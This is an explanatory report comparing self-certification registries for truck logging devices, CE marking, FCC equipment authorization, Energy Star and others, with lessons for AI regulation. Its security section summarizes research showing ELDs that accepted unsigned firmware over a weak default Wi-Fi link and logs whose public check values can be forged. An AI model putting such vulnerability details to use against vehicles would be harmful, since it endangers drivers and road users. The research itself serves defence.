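# Self-certification registries: lessons from truck logging devices, CE marking and FCC authorization for AI regulation

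## What self-certification is and how three schemes use it

Self-certification is a way of regulating products in which the maker declares that its product meets the legal requirements, without prior approval by an outside body. Governments use it for toys, LED light bulbs, and the devices that record truck drivers' working hours. It is one form of conformity assessment, the work of showing that a product meets its requirements. NIST, the US government's institute for standards and measurement, distinguishes the main forms by who issues the final statement that the product conforms. NIST calls the statement a supplier's declaration of conformity if the maker issues it, and a certification if an organization independent of both the maker and the user does. A maker can pay an outside laboratory to run every test and still self-certify, because the maker signs the declaration and is legally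 responsible for it.

A notebook computer sold in the United States goes through both self-certification and third-party certification. Its processor and other digital circuits give off radio noise as a by-product. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio interference, lets the manufacturer or importer make sure that this noise stays within the limits and declare that it does. The computer's Wi-Fi transmitter sends out signals on purpose and could interfere more with other radio services, so a third party must certify it. An accredited laboratory tests the transmitter, and a private organization called a Telecommunication Certification Body reviews the results and issues a grant before the computer goes on sale.

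Government approval would mean that officials examined the computer themselves and decided whether anyone could sell it. The FCC's certification route comes close to this in law, although private staff do the work. Under *Equipment Authorization Procedures* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, each grant names the private body that approved the product and lists the FCC as the issuing authority. The rules also give the FCC the final decision in a dispute.

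### Why governments choose it

Regulators usually choose self-certification because it is fast and cheap and they are short of staff. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US agency for truck and bus safety, gave these reasons in *Electronic On-Board Recorders for Hours-of-Service Compliance* (2007), which proposed rules for the forerunner of today's truck logging device. The agency judged that certification by an independent body would be "far too costly, burdensome, and time-consuming". It had seen the European Union struggle to set up an approval program for the digital tachograph, the European counterpart. It also argued that makers should be responsible for certification because they know their own hardware and software best, and that makers of earlier recorders had an excellent record over some 20 years. Self-certification, it said, would free its staff to pursue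 the rare carriers and drivers who misused the devices. The agency conceded that a fuller certification program might work slightly better, but at a disproportionate cost.

The weakest step in FMCSA's argument was its expectation that buyers would do part of the policing because trucking companies would want recorders that logged hours accurately. Much of the good record came from companies that had chosen to install recorders, and such companies are unusually honest customers. A company that the law forces to buy a recorder may prefer one that its drivers can fool. The electronics firm Siemens had told the agency that transport companies look after the computers that help them manage a fleet, but are more likely to tamper with a device that helps officers check their drivers. Tripmaster, another recorder company, called self-certification "open to interpretation and dishonesty" and complained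 that it left roadside inspectors, auditors and carriers to work out which devices complied.

J.B. Hunt, a large trucking company, also objected that most recorder makers were small businesses that probably could not compensate customers if FMCSA later found their devices non-compliant. Werner, another carrier, raised a similar objection and expected vendors' contracts to limit any claim. Both objections appear in FMCSA's *Electronic On-Board Recorders for Hours-of-Service Compliance* (2010), the final version of the rule. So part of what the agency and the maker save comes from passing a risk to the buyer, who has to pay for a replacement if the declaration turns out to be false.

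The FCC gave a different kind of reason for loosening its own scheme. Until 2017 it ran two self-approval procedures, the stricter of which required tests in an accredited laboratory. *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) merged the two and dropped the laboratory requirement, on the ground that testing technology, equipment and standards had all improved. A few commenters objected to relaxing the testing rules, but the FCC predicted that the change would not noticeably raise the risk of harmful interference. If a type of device later proves more likely to interfere, the FCC can require certification for it instead of self-approval.

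NIST's general advice is that a supplier's declaration suits cases where a non-compliant product would do little harm, where there are suitable penalties for selling one, and/or where authorities have a working way to remove it from the market. In *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) say that to apply this advice, each agency must estimate its own "confidence point", which is how sure it needs to be that products comply, given the harm from non-compliance and the expense of proving compliance. There is no formula for this estimate. They suggest asking, among other things, whether the industry has a documented history of compliance, whether the penalties deter violations, and how likely a recall is.

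By that test, an LED bulb that disturbs a neighbor's radio is an easy case for self-certification, and a truck logging device is a harder one. FMCSA (2015) estimated that compulsory logging devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year, which implies that a device that lets tired drivers hide their hours can cause deaths. When a bad device can kill people, a self-certification scheme depends heavily on its penalties and on how fast the agency can remove the device.

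### Truck logging devices in the United States

An electronic logging device, or ELD, takes data from a truck's engine and records when the truck is moving, so that inspectors can compare the driver's hours with the legal limits. Before ELDs, FMCSA already relied on self-certification for the simpler recorders it had regulated since 1988. The agency's 2010 rule kept self-certification despite considerable opposition. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents roadside inspectors, asked for third-party certification, although in the previous round of comments it had said this would add cost and little value. The technology company Qualcomm and the American Trucking Associations proposed a compromise they called "strong self-certification", with standardized paperwork, audits of the makers' evidence and a registry of conforming products. FMCSA adopted neither proposal. A federal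 appeals court struck down the rule in August 2011 because the agency had not addressed the use of the devices to harass drivers, and in 2012 Congress ordered the agency to make ELDs compulsory.

The 2015 rule required electronic logging devices (ELDs) for most drivers who had kept paper logs, with a deadline of December 18, 2017. It left certification to the makers but added an official public registry of devices. In 2007, FMCSA had refused to keep any such list, saying that the work was outside its expertise and would take too many resources. According to FMCSA's *ELD Registration and Certification* (2018), suppliers have been able to certify and register their devices online since February 16, 2016. Each registered vendor must certify that it has sufficiently tested every model and version. Carriers that need an ELD must choose one from the list, but a listing doesn't mean that the government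 has tested the device. According to Truckers News' *FMCSA creates new review process for electronic logging devices* (2025), the makers have certified the listed devices themselves and FMCSA has not necessarily approved them.

In December 2025, amid complaints about faked logs, FMCSA announced a stricter review of applications, but no independent body has to certify the devices. Lockridge (2025), in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*, reported that the agency had stopped short of third-party certification, and a week after the announcement Overdrive's *FMCSA moves against non-compliant ELDs* (2025) still described the registry as a list of self-certified devices. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* presented the review as a replacement for self-certification, which fits the facts less well. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing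 Our Roads* (2026) credits the new vetting with removing 42 non-compliant ELDs from the list.

### CE marking in the European Union

A manufacturer puts the letters CE on a product to declare that it meets the EU rules that apply to it. A product with the mark can move freely throughout the EU market. According to *CE marking*, an official EU guide for businesses, no central EU body grants permission to use the mark. The mark grew out of a style of lawmaking called the New Approach, in which directives set the essential safety requirements and standards supply the technical detail. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can also choose not to follow the standards and prove safety in another way.

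The European Parliament and Council overhauled the EU system in *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), which set out a range of assessment procedures from which lawmakers pick one or more for each type of product. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, written for American exporters, the manufacturer of many products does all the checks, compiles a technical file of test results and design documents, and signs the declaration of conformity. For riskier products, such as gas appliances, a notified body must carry out the assessment. This is an independent organization designated by an EU state. An unusual option between the two is an accredited unit inside the manufacturer's organization that does only conformity assessment and stays independent of the design and production departments.

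The manufacturer signs the declaration whichever procedure applies. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number appears next to the letters CE. The EU has a public database of notified bodies, called NANDO. It has no general public list of products that carry the mark, although some sectors, such as medical devices, have their own databases. National authorities carry out market surveillance, checking products after they reach the market, and can demand the technical file. The manufacturer must keep that file for at least ten years.

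### Equipment authorization by the FCC

The FCC's self-certification procedure is the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, or SDoC. The FCC created it in November 2017 by merging its two older procedures. It covers equipment that does not transmit radio signals on purpose, such as microwave ovens, computer peripherals and switching power supplies. The responsible company must be located in the United States. It files no application, and the product appears in no FCC database. The FCC's *Approval Guide* requires tests but lets the company use an unaccredited laboratory, as long as the laboratory keeps records of its facilities and measurements. The FCC can ask for the test report at any time.

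Phones, Wi-Fi equipment and most other transmitters need certification instead. The FCC lists the technical details of every certified product in a public database, and each product carries an identifying code, the FCC ID. A maker whose product qualifies for SDoC may still choose certification and later switch back to SDoC.

The FCC bars companies from self-certifying any product through SDoC if the US government names them as producers of equipment on its Covered List, a register of communications equipment that it considers a threat to national security. Their other equipment must go through certification even if it would normally need no authorization, and the listed equipment cannot be authorized at all. The authorization route here depends on who makes the product as well as on its risk of interference.

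The work is divided as follows:

| Scheme | Who tests | Who lists | Who checks later | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELDs | The maker | FMCSA, in a public registry | FMCSA and roadside inspectors | FMCSA, by deleting the device from the registry |
| CE marking, maker's own assessment | The maker, or a laboratory it hires | No general public list | National authorities | National authorities, by ordering the product off the market |
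| CE marking with a notified body | The maker and the notified body | No general public list of products | National authorities | National authorities; the notified body can also withdraw its certificate |
| FCC, SDoC | The maker, or any laboratory that keeps the required records | Nobody | The FCC | The FCC, though it has no listing to delete |
| FCC, certification | An accredited laboratory recognized by the FCC | The FCC, in a public database | The FCC and the certification bodies | The FCC, by revoking the grant |

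Of the three schemes, only the ELD scheme puts self-certified products on an official list. An accredited laboratory has tested the phones in the FCC's database, whereas entries on the government's ELD list rest on the makers' own evidence. The list shows carriers which devices they may legally use, but it is easy to mistake it for a judgment on whether the devices work.

The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, follows the CE model. Under it, the makers of most high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can assess their own products and affix the CE marking. Under any of these schemes, a bad product can go through five steps: the maker declares that it complies, the product is listed if a registry exists, the maker or the user cheats, the authorities detect the cheating, and the product is removed from the market.

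## What the maker declares and what evidence stands behind it

The declaration is brief in all three schemes. A maker of truck logging devices completes a web form, a kettle maker in the EU signs a statement, and an importer of computer monitors in the United States adds a few lines to the manual. The schemes differ more in what evidence the maker must keep, for how long, and who can see it.

### What each maker has to declare

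FMCSA sets out the ELD declaration in section 5 of its technical specification. The provider first registers its contact details and names a person authorized to certify. It must then certify that each version "has been sufficiently tested" against the functional requirements, under the conditions in which drivers would use the device. The provider cannot certify on the website until it has disclosed ten items. Five identify the product: its name, model number, software version, a picture or screenshot, and an identifier unique to that model and version. Four explain how to use or check it: the user's manual, instructions for sending records to an inspector, a summary of malfunctions, and a procedure for verifying that a data file is authentic. The tenth is a statement of how the provider tested the product.

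FMCSA publishes all of this except the certifying person's name, the email address and phone number, and the authentication procedure. Before buying a device, a trucking company can therefore read how the maker tested it. But Section 5 requires the maker only to describe its tests, not to submit the results, name the laboratory or keep a technical file. The test procedures that FMCSA (2017) published to help makers are not binding, so a maker can fill in the tenth item whether it ran all of them or only a few.

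The simplest procedure for CE marking is Module A, in which the maker alone assesses the product, a process the EU calls internal control. The European Commission describes self-assessment as an option for products of low risk and complexity, and expects the manufacturer to carry out every check that an outside body would otherwise do. Makers of household electrical goods use Module A under *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), and declare on their "sole responsibility" that the equipment complies.

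The evidence for that declaration is in the technical file, which must be detailed enough for an authority to judge the product from it. According to nlfnorm.cz's *Module A*, a translation on a Czech website, the file must list the applicable requirements, analyze the product's risks, and cover its design, manufacture and operation as far as the assessment needs them. In practice that means drawings, calculations, test reports and a list of the standards the maker followed. The manufacturer also writes a declaration for each product model. It must keep the declaration and the file for ten years after the product goes on the market, according to the text of Module A on the legal website Lexaris. Authorities can ask for both, but buyers have no general right to see the file. Buyers can therefore learn less about the testing of a CE-marked kettle than a trucker can about an ELD, even though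 the kettle's maker has to hold far more evidence.

Under the FCC's self-certification route, SDoC, the responsible party measures the product's emissions, or uses another procedure that the FCC accepts, and keeps the results. The FCC rules in the eCFR require a compliance statement with each product, in the manual or on a separate sheet. The statement must identify the product, declare that it complies with the rules, and give the responsible party's name, address and telephone number or internet contact. The responsible party must be in the United States, so that the FCC has someone within reach of American law when the factory is overseas. This is normally the manufacturer, or the importer if the product comes from abroad, though a retailer can agree to take over the duty.

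The FCC prescribes the test records in much more detail than the statement. The records must give the date of testing, the name of the laboratory or person, the measurement procedure, the equipment used and how the tester arranged the cables. At least two drawings or photographs must show the set-up that produced the highest emissions. The records must also list any changes the laboratory made to the sample to make it pass. The person responsible for the testing and an official of the responsible party must both sign the report. The company must keep these records for two years after it stops marketing the product, a year longer than for certified equipment, presumably because the FCC has no copy of its own. A company that fails to hand over records or a sample within 21 days of a request risks a fine. The company may not advertise the declaration as anything more than its own finding that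 the product can comply.

### How standards create a presumption of conformity

EU product laws often state their essential requirements in general terms, for example that electrical equipment must not endanger people. A harmonised standard turns such a requirement into something a laboratory can test, such as how much current may leak from a metal casing. A manufacturer that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities can still act against a dangerous product, but they have to show what is wrong with it. A manufacturer that does not follow the standard has to explain in the technical file how its own design meets the requirement, and an official may disagree.

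The presumption extends only to what the standard covers, so a standard on electric shock gives no presumption about radio interference. If the standard overlooks a hazard, every product that follows it may share the defect, even though each technical file will look complete. Where no standard exists yet, each manufacturer has to interpret the general requirement for itself, so two honest makers can sign the same declaration and mean different things by it. Makers of AI systems have faced this problem while the standards for the EU AI Act run late.

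### Why some declarations are easier to check than others

The FCC's limits on radio noise are among the easiest requirements to check. Between 30 and 88 megahertz, the radio noise from a home computer may not exceed 100 microvolts per meter at a distance of three meters. The rules refer to published measurement methods and require a laboratory that needs a validated test site to revalidate it at least every three years. If the FCC doubts a declaration, it can obtain another unit and repeat the measurement. Results vary somewhat between laboratories and units, but a product that far exceeds the limit will fail in any laboratory.

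The ELD specification also contains many precise requirements. According to the eCFR, a device must record a malfunction if it loses its connection to required data, such as the engine's, for more than 30 minutes in total over 24 hours. It must also log an engine start or stop within one minute. A tester can check both requirements in a truck by unplugging a cable, starting and stopping the engine, and timing the device's response.

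However, some of the precise requirements do little to prevent false logs. Each event in a driver's log must carry a check value, calculated by a formula in the specification. The device converts the characters in ten fields, such as the time, mileage and location, into numbers and adds them up. It keeps the last eight binary digits of the sum, rotates them three places to the left, and combines them with a fixed number, 11000011, using "exclusive or", which gives 1 wherever the two digits differ. If the sum is 1,000, the last eight digits are 11101000, the rotation gives 01000111, and the check value is 10000100. An inspector's software can repeat this calculation to detect a corrupted record. But the formula is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who changes a record can also calculate a matching check value. Testing that the device follows the formula therefore doesn't show whether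 the log is true.

The requirements that matter most for honesty are harder to test. For example, a device must retain the original record when a driver edits it. A tester can make a hundred edits and find the original every time, but the software may still contain a hidden command that erases it. Someone would have to examine the code to rule that out, and section 5 does not require the maker to disclose it. The declaration is also hard to check, because section 5 does not define "sufficiently tested". FMCSA can show that a device fails a function, but it would struggle to show that the maker's testing was insufficient.

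### Security reviews of self-certified ELDs

A declaration covers only what the rules require, and the rules for ELDs require very little computer security. The first public review to expose this was *Heavy Trucks and Electronic Logging Devices* (Thuen, 2017), which presented the security firm IOActive's tests of off-the-shelf ELDs from three manufacturers. The registry held just over 70 devices when IOActive bought them. IOActive took the hardware apart and analyzed the firmware, the software built into a device. The makers had shipped the devices with debugging functions switched on, firmware that was easy to extract, no encryption for communications, and no secure boot, a check that stops a device from starting up with altered software. At a separate training event, students with no previous experience extracted firmware and noticed the missing encryption after two days of classes and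 two days of practice. They rated the security "low to non-existent".

The National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a trade body for freight carriers, passed these findings on to the industry. It also reviewed FMCSA's test plan itself, though it was not a partner in the tests. NMFTA's *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Cybersecurity Bulletin* (2017) reported that the plan mentioned encryption for sending data to FMCSA's servers or by email, but contained no specific security requirements for the device. IOActive had also noticed that the quality assurance section contained only the placeholder "Insert the Quality Assurance program here."

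Three devices are a small sample, and the two accounts differ on how IOActive chose them. Thuen says the suppliers were chosen at random, while NMFTA calls them entry-level providers. The results may therefore not hold for the established companies that had most of the market. The slides are also deliberately general and do not demonstrate an attack on a truck.

Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily (2024), of Colorado State University, supplied that demonstration seven years later in *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security*. They reverse-engineered a common ELD that plugs into a truck's diagnostic port. Its Wi-Fi was on by default, with a predictable network name and a weak password that they could find through a basic internet search. Another interface accepted new firmware without a password. The device checked each new file for errors but did not require a digital signature to prove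 that the file came from the maker. The researchers altered the firmware and recalculated the check values, and the device accepted the altered version.

The researchers first tested the altered firmware on a bench, using recorded truck data in place of a real vehicle. Then they drove a 2014 Kenworth truck along an empty airfield at about 20 miles per hour, while a passenger in a car beside it connected to the ELD by laptop. Replacing the firmware took 14 seconds. About 20 seconds later, the ELD began flooding the truck's internal network with engine commands, and the truck slowed down.

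Jepson and colleagues also propose a "worm", malicious software that would spread from one truck's ELD to the next, but the evidence for it is weaker. They tested it on development boards with the same type of chip, not on ELDs, and found that the boards could connect across about 120 feet of a full parking lot. The drive-by attack was tested on one ELD model in one truck. Many newer trucks have gateways that block suspicious messages, although Chatterjee, one of Jepson's co-authors, and others had earlier found ways around some of them. Jepson and colleagues did find similar designs in other ELDs. By their analysis, the roughly 880 devices on the registry were only a few tens of distinct models, because many companies sell the same hardware under their own brand.

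NMFTA has since reached a similar conclusion by comparing firmware and mobile apps (*White-Labeled ELDs*). Ohr, in *White-labeled and vulnerable*, puts the share at roughly three-quarters of some 1,050 registered devices. Ohr is NMFTA's chief operating officer and was arguing for compulsory independent testing, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the university researchers had no part in that campaign and saw the same pattern. Hundreds of separate declarations can therefore rest on one underlying product, and some of the companies that sign them may know little about the firmware. None of the resellers' apps that Jepson and colleagues tried prompted the user to change the insecure factory settings.

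None of this proves that any of the declarations were false. The FBI's *Electronic Logging Device Cybersecurity and Best Practices* (2020) warned that the ELD mandate set no cybersecurity or quality assurance requirements for suppliers, and advised trucking companies to question suppliers directly. Sharon Reynolds, security chief at the ELD supplier Omnitracs, told Heavy Duty Trucking that FMCSA's rules did require encryption of stored and transmitted data. Even so, a maker could meet those rules and still leave the device open to anyone parked nearby.

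The mandate also created part of the danger. An ELD has to record engine hours, and under the industry's standard for truck networks an engine may report them only on request. Jepson and colleagues point out that the device must therefore be able to send messages to the truck as well as receive them. FMCSA required makers to connect their devices to the engine but not to control who else could use the connection.

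### What happens when the product changes

A declaration describes the product as it was when the maker tested it. For ELDs, FMCSA ties the certification to each model and version, and the software version is one of the ten items. Taken literally, this requires a maker to certify again whenever it releases new software. Section 5 does not define how large a change makes a new version, so the same rule covers fixing a spelling mistake on the screen and rewriting the logging function. The maker also supplies the version number, so an inspector who reads it on the screen cannot tell whether the software behind it has changed.

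An FCC Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC) covers every physical unit that is "identical" to the tested sample, which the eCFR defines as identical within the variation expected from mass production. The responsible party warrants that later units match and that its records still describe them. If it makes a change that worsens the emissions, it must evaluate the product again but need not tell the FCC. If another company modifies the product without permission, that company becomes responsible for it, unless the product is imported after the modification, in which case the importer does.

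For certified equipment, such as phones, the FCC is stricter and sorts changes by their effect. The eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* allows three classes of "permissive change" without a new certification:

| Change | Example | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | A new part that does not worsen the reported characteristics | Nothing |
| Class II | A new part that worsens them, though they stay within the limits | Submit test results and wait for acceptance before selling |
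| Class III | New software that takes a software-defined radio outside its approved frequency range, modulation type or maximum power | Submit test results and wait for acceptance before loading the software |

Larger changes, such as redesigning the circuits that set the frequency, require a new certification. Anyone may make software changes that do not affect the radio emissions, without filing anything.

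The third class exists because some radios can change their frequency or power through software alone, a case the FCC's *Software Defined Radios* (2001) addressed. Previously a maker had to wait for a new approval before selling a transmitter with a new frequency or power. The FCC eased this process, but makers of these radios must take steps to ensure that only approved software can be loaded, such as requiring an electronic signature. The ELD that Jepson and colleagues studied had no such protection. Its maker could have tested and declared one version while a truck ran another that neither the maker nor the driver had chosen.

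Under CE marking, a declaration can go out of date even when the product stays the same. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires manufacturers to have procedures to keep series production in conformity, and to take account of changes in both the design and the harmonised standards. If the standard for kettles is revised, a kettle maker has to check whether next year's kettles still comply. This is manageable for a product whose design changes every few years, but harder for software that its maker updates every week, and harder still for AI systems that keep learning after sale.

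### Whether compliant devices made the roads safer

A device can match its declaration in every respect and still not achieve the rule's purpose. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), summarized in the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, tested this for the ELD mandate. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, starting almost a year before the mandate took effect. Its control group was eight large carriers that had installed ELDs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study compared them with the smaller carriers most likely to have waited until the law required ELDs.

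The mandate improved compliance with the limits on working hours. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations afterwards, although small carriers still broke the limits more often than the control group. But single-truck carriers also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. The researchers suggest that because many drivers earn more by covering more miles, they tried to fit the miles in by driving faster once a device strictly limited their hours. They call this "offense displacement", in which people commit less of a monitored offense and more of another. ELDs do not enforce speed limits, so even devices that fully met the specification would not have prevented the speeding.

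The study compares owners of a single truck with eight large fleets, which is imperfect because the two groups may respond differently to fuel prices, freight rates or delays at warehouses. The data also include just five months of full enforcement, because federal regulators began enforcing the mandate only in April 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Finally, the 43% is based only on violations that inspectors recorded. If some drivers had found ways to make an ELD show false hours, inspectors would have missed those violations, and the real improvement would be smaller.

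The finding on crashes is the more damaging one for the mandate, and it does not depend on what the logs show. The mandate was meant to prevent crashes, but FreightWaves reported that the US government could not confirm whether it had improved safety.

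## What registries check before listing a product

The easiest check a registry can make is whether the application form is complete. Staff can also confirm that the applicant exists, compare the application with earlier ones, read the test report or try out the product. FMCSA's registry of truck logging devices at first checked only that the form was complete, as did several other lists based on companies' own declarations. Some added further checks once it became clear what this check missed.

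### The original ELD process

For almost ten years, makers could put an ELD on FMCSA's public list just by completing an online form. They supplied the ten items described above and certified that the device complied. They certified this under "penalty of perjury", according to FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters*.

The threat of perjury only deters people whom American prosecutors can find, so it is clearly weaker against a company with an overseas office and an unverified email address. Lockridge quotes Danielle Chaffin of Revenova, a transport software company, who reviewed dozens of ELD providers and found that most were foreign-owned or operated from abroad, though this was one person's informal survey. FMCSA acknowledged that the old process made it easier to register non-compliant devices and to re-register revoked ones.

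### The vetting announced in December 2025

On December 1, 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a "complete overhaul" of the process. Applications used to go straight from the maker's certification to the public list. Staff now first verify the contact information, technical specifications and images of the device, then look for fraud by comparing the application with the agency's lists of active, inactive and revoked devices and with other pending applications.

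FMCSA places each application in one of four categories. Category 1 applications are approved. In Category 2, FMCSA is waiting for information it requested from the applicant. In Category 3, the agency needs to assess the application further and may ask for more documents. Category 4 applications are denied.

FMCSA has not explained in detail how staff carry out these checks, but their nature limits what they can find:

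| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contact information | An invented company or a dead phone number | A real company that sells a bad device |
| Technical specifications | A required function missing from the paperwork | A function that exists on paper but doesn't work |
| Images | A picture copied from another product | Anything inside the device |
| Comparison with other devices | A revoked device under its old details | The same software with a new name, owner and casing |

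The comparison is difficult because many ELDs are the same product sold under different brands. A new application will often resemble an existing device for innocent reasons, so staff can't reject every match. They have to work out whether the applicant is an ordinary reseller or the owner of a revoked device who is applying again.

FMCSA still doesn't test any device in a laboratory or a truck. The trucking consultant Brandon Wiseman, whom Lockridge also quotes, calls its involvement "procedural rather than technical", though he expects it to keep out some of the worst products. FreightWaves makes the more serious criticism that finding a hidden function for altering logs would require deliberately attacking the device, which FMCSA doesn't have the resources to do. The vetting also doesn't change the specification. After a fatal crash in 2022, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended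 that ELDs record who logs drivers in and who edits their accounts, but a device that doesn't do this can still pass.

There is little evidence so far on how well the vetting works. Transport Topics reported that FMCSA gave no timeline for introducing it. When trucknews.com published *FMCSA outlines new plan to stop ELD cheating*, the agency had not answered the website's question about whether the vetting would affect devices already on the list. The vetting probably has affected them, since the Department of Transportation credits it with 42 removals.

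FMCSA removed far more devices in November 2026. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reported 133, the most FMCSA had ever removed at one time. Three days later, FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gave the lower figure in its title. Either number is large for a registry of around a thousand devices. This probably means both that FMCSA has become better at finding bad devices and that a great many had got onto the list in the first place. But removals are a poor measure of vetting. Better measures would be how many applications FMCSA has denied and how many of the devices it approved after December 2025 it later removed.

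In October 2026, less than a year after the overhaul, FMCSA was considering further changes to its oversight of ELDs, according to *FMCSA's Barrs* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). After the November removals, the American Trucking Associations, which already supported third-party certification, called for a rethink of how ELDs are approved.

### Invented products on the Energy Star list

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has tested what the Energy Star registry would accept. Energy Star is the government's voluntary label for energy-saving products, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran it together at the time. Manufacturers reported their own energy data for most products, and the program listed those that qualified.

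For *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO investigators invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, mailboxes and phone numbers. All four became Energy Star partners. Over nine months, the investigators submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two, and had not responded on the other three when GAO withdrew them.

A quick look should have been enough to reject some of the 15 products. One was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was a room air cleaner, which the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Others were plausible but came with remarkable figures, such as a heat pump supposedly more efficient than any on the list. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes of the application and listed a refrigerator within a day.

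Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. In two of those cases the requirement worked because Energy Star had chosen the verifier. In another, GAO got around it by certifying that the product met an ozone safety standard. So it mattered a lot who picked the verifier and whether anyone contacted it.

GAO tested only whether products could get onto the list, not products on sale, so its result of 15 out of 20 doesn't show how many real refrigerators used more power than their makers claimed. Officials replied that they had tests of products on the market and that competitors reported one another. Those are reasonable safeguards against a real company with a weak product, but they don't help with a product that nobody can buy and test. The listing was still valuable, because some of the invented products qualified for tax credits or rebates, and real businesses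 contacted the fake companies to place orders.

Within weeks, in April 2010, EPA stopped approving products for the program automatically and began reviewing each application along with a full laboratory report. From 2011 it also required tests in an accredited laboratory and certification by an independent body, which ended self-certification for the label.

FMCSA's new vetting roughly matches the first half of that reform but doesn't require a laboratory report. A reviewer who looked at the pictures would presumably have rejected the gasoline alarm clock. The refrigerator would have been harder to catch because it had an ordinary description and a believable number.

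### Wrong and outdated entries

Most bad entries come from typing errors or from companies that stop meeting the requirements after joining the list.

Since 2019, suppliers of refrigerators, televisions, lamps and other products with an EU energy label have had to enter each model in the European Product Registry for Energy Labelling (EPREL) before selling it. Shoppers can see the label and the main figures, which they can also reach by scanning a code on newer labels. Only the authorities can open the technical documents. EPREL collects more than FMCSA does, so an inspector who doubts a refrigerator's rating can look up the evidence without asking the maker for it.

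Suppliers enter the data themselves and are legally responsible for it. Software can reject a blank field or a letter where a number belongs, but it can't detect a misplaced decimal point if the resulting number is plausible, and it can't check how much power a refrigerator actually uses. Both kinds of error appear on the same official page as the correct entries.

The European Commission later required suppliers to prove their identity, typically with an electronic seal that a trust service issues only after confirming who the company is. This makes it harder to register products under a false name and gives inspectors a company to pursue when an entry is wrong. Suppliers still provide their own figures, and the EU's database of high-risk AI systems will likewise depend on what providers enter.

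Under Safe Harbor, which ran from 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from the EU if they certified to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles. They had to renew the certification every year, and the department published a list of their names.

The Australian consultancy Galexia reviewed the whole list in *The US Safe Harbor – Fact or Fiction?* (2008). The list had 1,597 entries, of which 1,109 remained after Galexia removed duplicates, defunct companies and companies whose certification had lapsed. Only 348 of these met what Galexia considered the most basic requirements, which included offering customers an independent and affordable way to resolve disputes. Galexia also found 206 organizations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. When it repeated the review in 2013, it counted 427 such claims.

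The figure of 348 depends on how strictly one reads the principles, and Galexia read them strictly. The lapsed entries and false claims are easier to verify, because anyone could compare a company's website with the list. The department could have found the same problems by reading the companies' privacy policies, and it could have removed or clearly marked the companies that missed a renewal. Hardly anyone was doing this routine work, so nearly a third of the list was out of date or duplicated.

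Checking applications also doesn't stop companies from falsely claiming membership. A company that never applies, or that lets its certification lapse, can still say it is a member. The list reveals the false claim only to customers who check it.

### The FCC's case against a registry, and its change of mind

The FCC keeps no database of SDoC products, according to *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter. In 1996, the FCC let makers of personal computers and their accessories approve their own products under a forerunner of SDoC. It chose not to require them to file information because it decided that filing would only create paperwork and "would not provide any added assurance of compliance" if the makers followed the measurement procedures and a competent laboratory did the testing. The FCC's database was also organized by FCC ID, which self-certified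 products did not have.

A filing that nobody at the FCC reads does not make a product more likely to comply, but a list of products is still useful. It shows the authority which products exist and who is responsible for them, so staff can pick some at random and test them. It also lets a customs officer or a shop check a claim of compliance without writing to the manufacturer.

The FCC took back its 1996 reasoning in July 2026. In its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the FCC said it "can no longer presume" that companies consistently follow the measurement procedures or that competent laboratories do the tests. It added that its databases could now handle the information and that equipment authorization now also served national security. As long as nobody has to file anything, the FCC may not notice if a company on the Covered List uses SDoC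 despite the ban.

As evidence that testing had become less reliable, the FCC cited its removal of 28 entities from the authorization system over the previous year for improper conduct or unacceptable risks to national security. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the FCC did not say how many of the 28 were involved with SDoC. Laboratories that test only SDoC products also don't need FCC recognition, so the agency has none to revoke. The FCC contributed to the problem itself by dropping the requirement for an accredited laboratory in 2017.

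The FCC now proposes that companies register every SDoC device. Each device would receive a unique number, which the agency would publish on its website. The FCC asked whether the number should appear on the product's label, whether the public should be able to see the supporting documents, and whether to limit registration to the types of equipment on the Covered List. It also asked whether companies should submit a list of the hardware and software components in each device, and how to enforce the requirement.

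Under the proposal, the FCC would issue a registration number without first reviewing the test results. The registry would therefore resemble the original ELD list. Buyers may be even more likely to mistake a listing here for approval, because the FCC wants the numbers to be comparable to FCC IDs, which do indicate an accredited test.

The FCC is also trying to address relabeled products, which caused much trouble on the ELD list. For certified equipment, it proposes that applicants disclose every brand and model name sold under one FCC ID. A similar field in an SDoC registry would let officials who find one bad power supply look up all the others that are the same inside. FMCSA's list has no such public field.

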